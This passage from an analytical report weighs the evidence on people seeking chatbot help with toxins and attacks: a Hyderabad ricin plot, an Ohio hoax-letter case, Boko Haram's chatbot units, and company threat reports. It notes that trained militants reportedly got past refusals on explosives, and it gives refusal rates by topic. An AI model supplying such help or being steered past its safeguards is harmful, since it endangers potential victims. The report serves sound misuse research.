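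The driver was Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a doctor from Hyderabad who had a medical degree from China and ran a small restaurant. Data on his phone led the ATS to two younger men from Uttar Pradesh, a tailor and a student, who had allegedly collected the guns near the Pakistani border and left them for him to pick up. An ATS official told the Indian news site ThePrint, in *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, that only the bag of weapons connected the doctor to the other two. The official also said that the younger men had scouted a market in Delhi, another in Ahmedabad, and the Lucknow office of a Hindu nationalist organisation.

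Police say a man called Abu Khadija, from Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, directed the doctor from abroad. ThePrint's sources place him in Afghanistan, while The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor’s ricin terror plot* places him in Pakistan.

The National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's federal counter-terrorism agency, took over the case in January 2026. In May it announced that it had charged all three men in a special court in Ahmedabad under India's anti-terrorism law, criminal code and Arms Act. The South First's *NIA files charges against three, including Hyderabad doctor, over bioterrorism conspiracy* (2026) quotes the agency's press release. According to the release, the handler had promised to make the doctor Islamic State's "Amir" (commander) of South Asia, and the doctor had turned his home into a secret laboratory for preparing ricin. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad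 doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) and News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) draw on the same release, so they don't corroborate its claims.

Sources spell the doctor's name differently, so a search for "Saiyed" alone could easily miss the charges. Most of the early coverage uses Saiyed, Shah's article uses Saiyyad, and another newspaper uses Sayed. The NIA calls him Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, and in places Moinuddin.

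### What ChatGPT contributed

WaterISAC's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* gives the most specific account of the doctor's use of ChatGPT, in about two sentences. According to the assessment, he followed detailed instructions from his handler on preparing ricin and "used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and sources". It adds that his browser and ChatGPT history showed that he had researched chemicals and where to get them.

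The assessment is weak evidence, though. WaterISAC shares security information among American water utilities, but the text comes from Indago Technologies, a company that sells report-writing software. Indago used the software to compile the assessment from 17 press articles. In a table at the end, Indago advertises that the job took an hour and 50 minutes and notes that nobody edited the software's draft except to format it. Indago gives its confidence level as "Confirmed" but also tells readers to verify critical details themselves.

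The first report of ChatGPT use was probably one of the three articles that Indago cites for the ChatGPT history: a News18 story from November 10, and articles from OpIndia and the Financial Express, both dated November 13. If it was the News18 story, the claim appeared three days after the arrest and came from anonymous officials, since the headline credits "sources". For the other sentence, Indago also cites The Federal's article, which doesn't mention ChatGPT but supports the part about the handler, who sent his instructions over the messaging app Telegram.

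By August 2026 the claim had appeared in the research literature. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), an essay for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, presents the case as an early example of a toxin plotter getting knowledge from AI. The essay's only source for the chatbot is Indago's assessment, so the two are not independent accounts.

The lead investigator who spoke to The New York Times is a better source for the claim and should know what was on the devices, but the investigator's remark about AI-powered Google searches is hard to interpret. By late 2025, ordinary Google searches often produced unrequested AI-written summaries, so some of the reported AI use may have been ordinary searching.

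The NIA's press release mentions the handler, the home laboratory, the guns, an oath of allegiance and homemade flags, but not ChatGPT. The release summarizes a much longer chargesheet, which sets out the investigators' accusations and evidence and may mention the chatbot. The agency does sometimes treat such evidence as important. *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the agency's 7,500-page chargesheet on the car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort, three days after the doctor's arrest, cites a defendant's use of ChatGPT. The omission from the ricin release is therefore weak evidence that the agency didn't think ChatGPT mattered much in that case. The two cases are easy to confuse, but the ATS official told ThePrint that police had found no connection between them.

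According to police accounts, the doctor had other sources of knowledge. Deccan Chronicle's *ATS Seizes Ricin Stocks from Hyderabad Flat* reports that he told interrogators he had been researching ricin for 15 years and had asked his professors about it at medical school. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so about 12 of those 15 years would have come before it. The newspaper adds that police found online searches on his laptop about ricin's effects on the body, but it doesn't mention a chatbot. Gujarat Samachar mentions "chat history" containing detailed instructions for preparing ricin, but these were messages from the handler in Pakistan, not from a chatbot.

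The figure of 15 years is somewhat doubtful because it comes from a newspaper's account of an interrogation. Suspects can boast, officers can exaggerate, and Indian law generally bars prosecutors from using a confession to police as proof of guilt. But if police do have the messages, there is evidence beyond a confession for the claim about the handler's instructions.

The doctor probably did use ChatGPT, and if he used it to find materials for a ricin attack, the case counts as an attempt to use a chatbot for biological harm. The uplift was probably small, because he had medical training and a handler who told him what to do, and he lived in a country that grows most of the world's castor beans. OpenAI's spokesperson also played down the chatbot's role. The company has an interest in doing so, but the police accounts also suggest that the role was small. The unpublished chat logs could change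 this assessment. If the doctor asked ChatGPT to explain the handler's instructions or work out why a step had failed, its help would have been much more valuable than a list of suppliers.

### Whether the doctor made ricin

Accounts of how far he got range from an unfinished experiment to barrels of poison.

News Arena India (2025) reported on November 10 that the doctor was allegedly preparing ricin. An ATS official then told ThePrint that the doctor hadn't completed the process. "They tried to make something," the official said, adding that police had sent samples to a forensic laboratory because they didn't know how pure the substance was. The same official said the process "seemed to be perfect", which is hard to reconcile with it being unfinished and the product untested.

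On November 13, The New Indian Express' *Guj ATS seizes chemical from Hyd doc's house* (2025) reported that a search of the doctor's home had turned up raw materials and an unidentified chemical. Deccan Chronicle reported that the ATS had seized a large quantity of ricin in barrels. Both reports may well describe the same search. Indago's list of sources includes an Indian Express article whose headline mentions a "hazardous" liquid in a drum, and a newspaper could easily have misreported a drum of unidentified liquid from a suspected ricin laboratory as a barrel of ricin.

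Later reports list less dramatic finds. ATS sources told NDTV that police had seized three kilograms of castor pulp, along with a solvent and equipment that could be used to make ricin (*ISIS-Backed Terrorist Plot Using Deadly Ricin Chemical Busted*, 2025). The Observer Research Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Terror Plot* (April 2026) notes that the authorities had reportedly sent the seized goods for analysis to find out what stage the doctor had reached. It was published five months after the arrest and gives no result.

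In May, the NIA accused the doctor of setting up a laboratory "for preparing" ricin, wording that describes the laboratory's purpose without alleging that he had made any. The Siasat Daily's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor in bioterror conspiracy linked to ISIS* went further, describing a laboratory where he had extracted the toxin.

The doctor probably started making ricin but did not finish. The NIA has not announced that the forensic laboratory found purified ricin, and it would have had a strong reason to do so, because that would be the most damaging fact in the case. The agency might be saving the result for the trial, but that is less likely. If the police are right about the castor pulp, even an unfinished effort keeps him on the ladder's rung for producing an agent.

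The men's plan is also unclear. Several newspapers described detailed schemes for mass poisoning, but the official cited by ThePrint said police had no details of how the men meant to use the ricin.

### The Ohio letters

A man from New Albany, Ohio, sent 92 threatening communications to more than 30 public officials between July 2024 and May 2025. Nearly 50 were letters containing a white powder, which he sometimes called ricin. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Albany man pleads guilty to threatening more than 30 public officials* (April 2026), a forensic review of his devices showed he had discussed his crimes with ChatGPT.

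He told ChatGPT that he had mailed threatening letters to politicians, and asked what charges and sentence he could face and what to expect in federal prison. The Justice Department doesn't accuse him of asking how to make a poison. It describes the powder as "purported to be poison", and his 31 guilty pleas include counts for false information and hoaxes, so the powder was almost certainly harmless.

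The case involved a chatbot, a mention of ricin and a conviction, but no one tried to get a chatbot's help with a toxin. A search of court records for "ChatGPT" and "ricin" would still return it.

### Poisonings at the edge of the subject

Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested a woman in October 2025 and accused her of putting prescription drugs in her estranged husband's energy drink. Detectives wrote in an affidavit that she had used ChatGPT between July and September to research lethal and incapacitating drug combinations, according to NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025). The case is borderline for this report because most medicines are neither biological agents nor toxins.

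The affidavit also says that she researched ricin and two poisonous plants, oleander and foxglove. NTD's account of that research doesn't specify whether she used ChatGPT, a search engine or a book. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, says she also used ChatGPT for the plant research. The case involves both a chatbot and a toxin only if she did, and an entertainment site's paraphrase isn't enough evidence to establish that. The Austrian report *Oleander, Rizinus* (NewsFlix, 2026) puts the plants first in its headline, although the criminal accusation was about prescription drugs.

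Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026. They couldn't prove an "overt act", partly because nobody had preserved the physical evidence and the husband had no medical records from the time, according to PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" an attempt on his life. These are one side's claims in a civil case, and the woman faces no criminal charge. But his complaint draws on chat logs, and if the suit goes ahead, a court may examine the chatbot's answers as well as the user's questions, which would be more than the public has learned about the conversations in the Indian case.

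Ricin killed a mother and daughter in southern Italy around Christmas 2025. A report from a poison control centre in Pavia confirmed the toxin in their blood, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The ricin mystery*. Investigators have been looking for the poisoner's online research but have not announced that a chatbot was involved. In early October 2026, prosecutors denied having found searches about ricin on the computers they had seized, as Zazoom's *Mamma e figlia avvelenate da ricina la Procura smentisce scoperta* (2026) reports. Less than two weeks later, police searched 21 computers at a secondary school. *Giallo della ricina, quelle strane chat del sedicente scrittore* (Scognamiglio, 2026) reports that they are also examining posts from summer 2025 by an anonymous, self-described writer interested in poisons that are hard to detect. The headline calls these posts "chat", but they appeared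 on Reddit, a discussion site. Results from the school computers are expected around mid-December and could still show that a chatbot was used.

In England, a teenager claimed on Snapchat to be making ricin. Police found an al-Qaeda training manual on his phone, and he told them he had been bored and only wanted to shock people, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *McKENZIE MORGAN SENTENCING REMARKS* (2026). The material on his phone included a ricin recipe, Black Country Radio's *Teenager inspired by Southport killer who planned attack on Oasis concert sentenced* reports. He pleaded guilty to possessing a document useful for terrorism. The manual is much older than ChatGPT, and he found it by searching for it, which supports OpenAI's argument that information about ricin was already accessible.

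The table grades these cases by what the documents and press reports say a chatbot supplied.

| Case | Legal position in early December 2026 | What the chatbot reportedly supplied | Basis for that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad doctor | Charged in May 2026; no reported verdict | Research on materials and where to get them | A lead investigator's remark and press reports, but not the NIA's release |
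| Ohio letters | Guilty plea in April 2026 | Answers about charges, sentencing and prison | Forensic review of the sender's devices |
| Charlotte | Charges dropped in April 2026; civil suit pending | Research on drug combinations; perhaps on plant toxins | An arrest affidavit, and chat logs cited in the husband's suit |
| Italian ricin deaths | Murder investigation | Nothing reported | None |
| English teenager | Guilty plea and sentence | Nothing reported; the recipe was in a manual | None |

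Only the Indian case combines a toxin, an alleged plan to use it, and an investigator's claim that a chatbot helped. Other cases may exist, involving ricin or something else, but they would be hard to find. Courts don't index cases by chatbot use, and police may have no reason to mention a chatbot when they have physical evidence such as chemicals.

### Chat logs as evidence

Prosecutors usually have to prove what a defendant intended or knew. People rarely tell a witness either, but they do tell chatbots. A chat log records the user's own words in order, often with dates, and American courts generally allow prosecutors to use a defendant's own statements. By asking ChatGPT his questions, the Ohio sender left investigators something close to a written confession. He would have had more protection if he had asked a lawyer the same questions, because that conversation would normally have been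 confidential.

Most of these logs surface only after police have a suspect, as in Ohio. In Charlotte, a handwritten note helped start the investigation. The husband found the note, which listed drugs, labelled some as "lethal", and included a reminder to "clear all conversations" in ChatGPT. He took it to the police, who then searched the couple's home and digital records.

Sometimes a criminal case begins when a chatbot company reports a user's messages to the police. Anthropic reported a Florida woman's messages about a sheriff's office, and she could face up to 15 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). Her case didn't involve a toxin, but a company could report a ricin case in the same way.

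A victim's chatbot log can also be evidence. OECD's *ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in Aurora Tila Stalking and Murder Case* (2026) describes an Italian case in which the victim's requests to ChatGPT for advice helped show that her killer had been stalking her. The chatbot had no part in the crime. Courts will probably see more such logs because more than a billion people use chatbots, so a rise in criminal cases that mention ChatGPT wouldn't show that more criminals were getting useful help from it.

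Chat logs also have gaps that a court must fill with other evidence. Investigators must connect the account to a person, since families share computers and passwords. They also need the chatbot's replies to show what help the user received. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objected that OpenAI had handed over only his client's side of the conversation. Detectives writing affidavits also pick the worst lines from months of messages. According to the Charlotte suit, the user also asked ChatGPT about work and parenting. A jury that saw only the questions about drugs would be misled about the conversations as a whole, though not necessarily about the crime.

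### Allegations, charges and convictions

Early police claims are the weakest evidence in these cases. Officials often speak anonymously, before laboratory results are available, and nobody cross-examines them. The conflicting stories about the doctor's barrels all appeared within about a week of his arrest.

A sworn affidavit is better, because an officer who lies in one can be punished, but it only has to show probable cause. This is a reasonable basis for believing that somebody committed a crime, which is far less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. FBI's *Rincker Affidavit* (2026), from an unrelated case, states that it is meant "to show merely that there is sufficient probable cause" for a criminal complaint. U.S. Department of Justice's *Sweet Springs Missouri man charged* (2026) also warns that the allegations in such a complaint are "accusations, not evidence of guilt".

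Indian investigators file a chargesheet at the end of an investigation, so the ATS had two months, and then the NIA about four, to correct mistakes in the ricin case. The chargesheet is still the investigators' account, and a judge must decide whether to proceed with the charges before the defence can contest them at trial. The NIA's description of the home laboratory therefore deserves more weight than the newspaper stories of November 2025, but less than a court's finding would.

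Prosecutors in Charlotte dropped the charges because they couldn't prove that the woman had acted, but that doesn't settle what she asked ChatGPT. Criminal law defines an attempt more narrowly than this report does. Under American law, a person must generally take a real step towards the crime, and research alone is seldom enough.

A conviction is the strongest evidence, but only of what the court had to decide. The Ohio man's guilty plea establishes that he sent threats and hoaxes. None of the offences depends on what he asked ChatGPT, so the account of those conversations rests on the forensic review rather than the plea. Likewise, if the Ahmedabad court convicts the doctor of conspiring to poison people, it may rely on the castor pulp, the guns and the handler's messages without deciding whether ChatGPT told him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere.

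## What terrorist plots and interviews show

The criminal cases mostly concern people acting alone or in very small groups. An armed organisation has more people, more money and often years of experience with weapons, so it might use a chatbot differently. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who specialises in terrorism and technology, studied the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. In her report, *God has helped us, and so will AI* (July 10, 2026), former members describe routinely using chatbots for help with bombs, captured weapons and battlefield tactics. Published accounts of the study don't mention anybody asking a chatbot about a biological agent or toxin.

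### The Boko Haram interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeastern Nigeria with 27 former members of two rival factions of the same movement, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, says the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

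In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says that even after almost a decade of work on Boko Haram, she needed to build a lot of trust to get people to talk. The news coverage doesn't explain how she chose the 27 interviewees or how many others turned her down, so it's unclear how well they represent the movement.

Accounts also disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025. But Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, from July 2026, says they happened over the previous year, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The later dates are probably right. According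 to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP story, the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, and one militant could speak about 2025. The earlier dates seem to be the period the militants described, which some journalists may have mistaken for the interview dates.

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. HSToday reports that foreign jihadist operatives trained ISWAP's commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. JAS got its training through different jihadist contacts.

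Both factions then set up units that questioned the chatbots for commanders. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives their size as five to 20 people. In Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera article, one former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots and passed their questions up the chain of command.

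Skai.gr's *ISIS και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of the same Al Jazeera article, reports that about 10 of the 27 spoke of using AI in connection with explosive devices. Members also described asking AI how to operate captured weapons, how to adjust tactics during a battle and, afterwards, what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men and lost 60, and had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

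Some of the advice did not clearly help. ISWAP used a chatbot to learn how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases, an idea from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

The testimony comes closest to biology when it mentions mass-casualty weapons. In a summary quoted by The Decoder, Juelich writes that some former members reported that the group "had previously considered mass-casualty weapons", but that its use of AI "remains conventional". The summary doesn't specify the kind of weapon. Juelich treats these reports as a warning about chemical and biological weapons, and ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has managed to acquire either kind.

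Chow makes the more alarming claim that terrorists have expressed enthusiasm for using AI to help develop mass-casualty weapons. In Juelich's summary, the members were enthusiastic about AI, and some said the group had once considered such weapons. Chow seems to have merged these two separate statements. The idea that Boko Haram might want unconventional weapons predates chatbots. The News Nigeria (2019) describes a government security strategy which warned that the group might use them if Islamic State obtained them.

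### Weighing the testimony

Through interviews, Juelich learned things that a company can't learn from its logs. For example, a question about jumping a motorcycle over a ditch looks like a question about stunt riding, and only somebody who was there could explain its purpose. The interviews also cover who received training, who had access, and what commanders did with the answers.

But the testimony comes without the chat logs, so nobody can check what the chatbots told the militants or whether it was correct. One former member said AI's advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. He may be right, but Boko Haram also had experienced bomb-makers and foreign trainers, so any improvement may have had other causes. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

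Some of the evidence is also second-hand. One former member quoted in HSToday said that "they" turned to the AI whenever something was unclear, apparently describing other people's conversations. Since the units restricted access, many members must have known about the chatbots mainly from what their commanders told them.

Defectors may exaggerate what they saw to seem important, or play down what they did to stay out of trouble. Most were also recalling events from a year or more earlier. But Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to catch inconsistencies. Members of rival factions also described similar units and training, and it's hard to see why they would have coordinated a false account. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

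Boko Haram very likely used chatbots in an organised way, but it is much less certain how much they helped. The lack of reported biological use is harder to assess, because an interviewee can only report what he knew about and chose to mention.

### Plots in Europe and North America

For *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (October 2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, collected plots from Europe and North America and looked for the use of generative AI in preparing violence. It left out the many militants who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.

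ICCT has identified "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, but it says it analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. The twelfth could be an older plot, or one of the numbers could be a mistake. "About a dozen" is accurate enough for most purposes.

Police often disclose very little about such cases. ICCT's opening example is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in "the potential planning of an attack" but have not released the details. A researcher can count that case without knowing whether the chatbot gave him a building plan, encouragement or nothing useful.

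Small Wars Journal summarises research by Broekaert and Webber, which found that AI-assisted plots increased significantly in 2025. The plotters used AI to learn and plan faster, to visualise scenarios, and to get step-by-step guidance. The German broadcaster DW mentions several foiled plots as well as attacks that caused death and damage. These examples don't give a success rate, and even a success rate wouldn't show that attacks succeeded because of the chatbot, since many attackers succeed without one.

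The ICCT paper mentions biological weapons when it reviews other people's research on what AI could help design. Its title and opening case suggest that bombs and school attacks are more typical of the plots themselves. Even if the dataset included no biological plots, that would be weak evidence because the dataset is so small. If one terrorist plot in a hundred involved a biological agent or toxin, a random dozen plots would still include none about 89% of the time.

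Outside the regions ICCT covers, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi, India, killed more than a dozen people on November 10, 2025. The National Investigation Agency formally alleges that a defendant used ChatGPT, but this has not been proven.

Several of the people Indian police arrested over the bombing were doctors. They presumably understood more biology than most militants, yet the weapon was a bomb. By contrast, police accuse the Hyderabad doctor of trying to make ricin.

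### Why militants ask about bombs

The simplest explanation is that militants ask about the weapons they already have. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which argues that groups often prefer low-tech methods because they are dependable. A bomb-maker can ask a chatbot about a fault and try the answer the same day. "Trial and error can kill you," a former fighter told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." Someone who asks about a pathogen would have to start a weapons programme before he could use the answer.

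This explanation fits the interviews very well, since the reported questions concern bombs, captured guns, motorcycles and troop numbers, all of which the factions already had. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups*, Klein similarly calls AI a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective but doesn't create new forms of terrorism. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that her research had also found terrorists using AI mainly for practical help.

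Groups may also hold back for political reasons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that terrorists who rely on local people for recruits and resources risk alienating them through indiscriminate, catastrophic violence. That may restrain some groups, but it's a poor explanation for Boko Haram, given that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International. Fear of infecting their own fighters seems a more plausible reason, though it wouldn't apply to a toxin.

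Laboratory work is another obstacle. Miotto, writing for the European Leadership Network, attributes the limits of Islamic State's chemical programme mainly to its members' low expertise. Few had the technical knowledge to get beyond low-grade mustard agent. Expertise doesn't guarantee success, though. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and ample money, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Both examples are chemical, but growing a pathogen also takes practical skill, and a chatbot can't do the laboratory work.

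The argument that laboratory work is too difficult is weaker for toxins. Miotto cites a 2018 ricin plot in Cologne as evidence that radicalised people could produce such a weapon without prior expertise. If difficulty were the whole explanation, groups like Boko Haram would avoid pathogens but might well ask about ricin, and nobody in the published accounts of Juelich's study mentions doing so. The availability of easier means better explains why nobody mentions it.

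AI companies' biological safeguards probably don't explain the lack of reported biological use. Most of the use that Juelich recorded took place in 2024, while Anthropic and OpenAI introduced much of their special protection for biology in 2025. HSToday lists weapons, explosives, military information and attack planning as the subjects on which chatbots refused the militants, but not biology. If the factions had tried biology and given up after refusals, somebody might have mentioned that too. Refusals about explosives didn't put them off. Former members described the refusals as manageable, and trained users often got past them.

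A test by Tech Against Terrorism, which studies extremists' use of technology, also counts against this explanation. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a repost of a DW article, reports that models refused questions about explosives around 80% of the time but questions about improvised chemical weapons only about a third of the time. If refusals determined what militants asked about, some of them should have moved from explosives to chemicals. The comparison is imperfect because chemical weapons aren't biological ones and the tested models may differ from those available in 2024. Biological safeguards may also deter more people now than they did in 2024.

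These sources may also have missed some militants' interest in biology. A commander planning to use a poison would have good reason to keep the plan from most of his men, and Juelich's interviewees seem not to have included top leaders. If one in twenty people at their level knew about a secret biological project, and the 27 interviewees were a random sample of those people, there would be about a 25% chance that none of the 27 knew. Any who did know might have kept quiet, because admitting to it could bring more trouble than talking about roadside bombs. The plot data have a similar gap, since police records and company records rarely cover the same people.

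However, the interviewees weren't especially guarded. They described making bombs and planning attacks, and some volunteered that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Someone determined to hide an interest in biological weapons would probably have avoided that subject. The group could have had a hidden project, but the evidence can be explained without one.

The availability of easier methods therefore seems to explain most of the pattern, with the difficulty of laboratory work as a further deterrent for pathogens. The effect of better chatbots depends on which of these matters more. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. If that is true of biological attacks, militants may start asking about them once they believe a chatbot can get them through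 the difficult steps. If militants simply prefer bombs, better chatbots will mostly help them make more effective ones.

The interviews support the second forecast, but they cover one movement and mostly one year. A change would probably appear first with toxins, because they need the least laboratory skill. Alexe worries about this, and argues that chatbots could help people who want to poison others reach a feasible plan faster. Islamic State operatives helped to teach Boko Haram to use chatbots, and Indian police say that an Islamic State handler gave the Hyderabad doctor his instructions for ricin. If the police are right, at least one person in the Islamic State network was already interested in toxins as well as bombs.

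## How rare documented attempts are

Two people in the public record probably tried to get a chatbot's help with poisoning someone. One is the ChatGPT user who asked for ricin and spoke of killing their parents, though they may have been joking. The other is the Hyderabad doctor whom Indian investigators accuse of trying to make ricin for Islamic State. No court has reached a verdict in that case. The hundreds of ChatGPT users whom OpenAI suspended very likely include more, but published reports don't give a number.

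### The tally

The table sorts what has become public since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The rows use different units, so their numbers can't be added together.

| Rung | What is on the public record | Unit | Probable attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious question | No count, but probably many of the "hundreds" who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons | Users | None, by definition |
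| Question with stated harmful intent | The ricin request, and an unknown number of the other "hundreds" | Users | At least one |
| Sustained or concealed work | Anthropic's five cases, and about 35 research efforts from its 30-day sweep, most of them ordinary science | Research projects | None established |
| Acquiring materials | No chatbot user known to have got this far, and no further, with intent to harm | People | None |
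| Producing an agent | The Hyderabad doctor | Plots | One, if the accusation holds |
| Attack | No biological attack with material help from a chatbot | Attacks | None |

The count of two is a minimum, and the total would be several hundred if every suspended ChatGPT user had meant harm. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from one unpublished set of conversations, and OpenAI could reduce it with little work. If outside experts read 50 of the conversations chosen at random and found stated harmful intent in five, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 22%, which is a wide range but much narrower than the current 0 to 100%.

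A few other cases might count. The Charlotte woman would be a third person if she asked ChatGPT about plant toxins and meant to use them, but prosecutors dropped the charges. CybersecAsia mentions similar attempts to get dangerous guidance from other companies' chatbots, but gives no number and says it is unclear whether those users were malicious or testing the systems. The Boko Haram interviews add no known biological attempts.

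Counting messages instead of people would give very different results. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and so might count for more than all the suspended ChatGPT users combined, despite giving no sign of wanting to hurt anyone.

### Company threat reports since 2024

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). The report's summary lists scams, malicious cyber activity, covert influence operations, and authoritarian governments' efforts to control people or coerce other states, but it doesn't mention biology.

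The 2026 reports seem to follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) emphasises that threat actors combine several AI models with ordinary websites and social media accounts. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* describes some of the report's cases, including a fake dating service that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month and an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs. In August, OpenAI disclosed a pro-Russian operation that promoted a think tank with misattributed research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

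None of these accounts includes a biological case. Yet OpenAI published several of the reports in the same months that, according to the Wall Street Journal, hundreds of people were asking ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. The omission may be innocent, since the reports mostly cover organised networks rather than individuals asking about ricin. Still, a company's threat reports can leave out biology even when the company has found something.

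Anthropic's September 2026 threat report was its first to present biological cases. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier disclosure of this kind by a private company, which covers its own threat reports from March, August and November 2025. The Washington Examiner also calls the September report the industry's first known admission of this kind, and Volz writes that earlier examples generally came from research settings.

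Google and Microsoft also publish reports on threats. Anthropic cites a Google report on rivals who covertly copy AI models and a July 2026 Microsoft report on a hacking technique that targets hotel guests. Neither is about biology. The main evidence that the two companies' other publications since 2024 describe no biological case is Anthropic's general statement. That evidence is reasonably good, because a company about to claim a first has a reason to check, but Anthropic qualifies the statement with "to our knowledge" and could have missed a case.

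Four large companies have therefore produced only one known publication with biological cases in almost three years.

### Comparison with computer crime

Other kinds of misuse leave a much larger record. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail for a thorough assessment. Of the accounts analysed, 560 were used to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 were used to move deeper into a network the user had already broken into.

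Anthropic's figures of 832 for cyber misuse and five for biological misuse don't show how much more common cyber misuse is, because the cases were selected differently. The 832 are accounts that Anthropic could study in detail, while the five are cases it picked because they were notable. One of the five also involved a platform with dozens of scientists. Comparing the 832 with the "hundreds" of users OpenAI suspended would instead overstate how common biological misuse is relative to cyber misuse, because the 832 account holders were engaged in malicious activity, whereas many of the ChatGPT users may only have asked a question.

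Some of the gap between the fields is surely real, since a criminal can write malware with a chatbot, use it the same afternoon and get paid, without needing a laboratory. Part of the gap also exists because cybercrime is easier to recognise. Stolen passwords and a ransom demand are far more reliable signs of a crime than a question about a virus.

Anthropic also has enough cyber cases to measure change over time. It rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. With hundreds of accounts, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Five hand-picked biological cases can't support this kind of comparison, so nobody can yet tell from published data whether biological misuse is rising or falling.

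### Denominators

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. "Hundreds" of people could mean anything from 200 to 900, or roughly 2 to 8 in every 10 million users.

This fraction is rather crude because its numerator and denominator cover different periods. The numerator covers about a year, according to The Decoder, while the denominator is the number of people who used ChatGPT in one week. More people must have used it over the whole year, so the true yearly share of detected users is lower. If ChatGPT averaged a billion weekly users over 50 weeks, and each of the 500 asked in only one of those weeks, then about one user in 100 million asked in a given week. The numerator also leaves out anyone OpenAI didn't notice, which biases the estimate downward.

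Most of those billion people use ChatGPT for emails, homework and recipes, so a more useful denominator would be the number who ask detailed questions about pathogens or poisons. OpenAI hasn't published that number. If it were 10 million a year, the 500 would be one in 20,000 rather than one in two million.

An engineer designing a classifier needs the rate, because it determines how many false alarms there will be for each real case. For public safety, the number of people matters far more. If ChatGPT gained another billion harmless users, the rate would fall by almost half, but the 500 people would be just as dangerous.

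Rates are harder to estimate for Claude. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in its sweep but didn't say how many accounts or institutions it had looked at, so readers can't calculate a rate. The review of its contractors' conversations has a known denominator, but paid contractors don't represent the public well.

### The record before chatbots

Small counts are less surprising given how few biological attacks by non-state actors have been found. Researchers disagree about the number because they count different things. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts one attack from 1984, in which a religious cult, the Rajneeshees, contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella.

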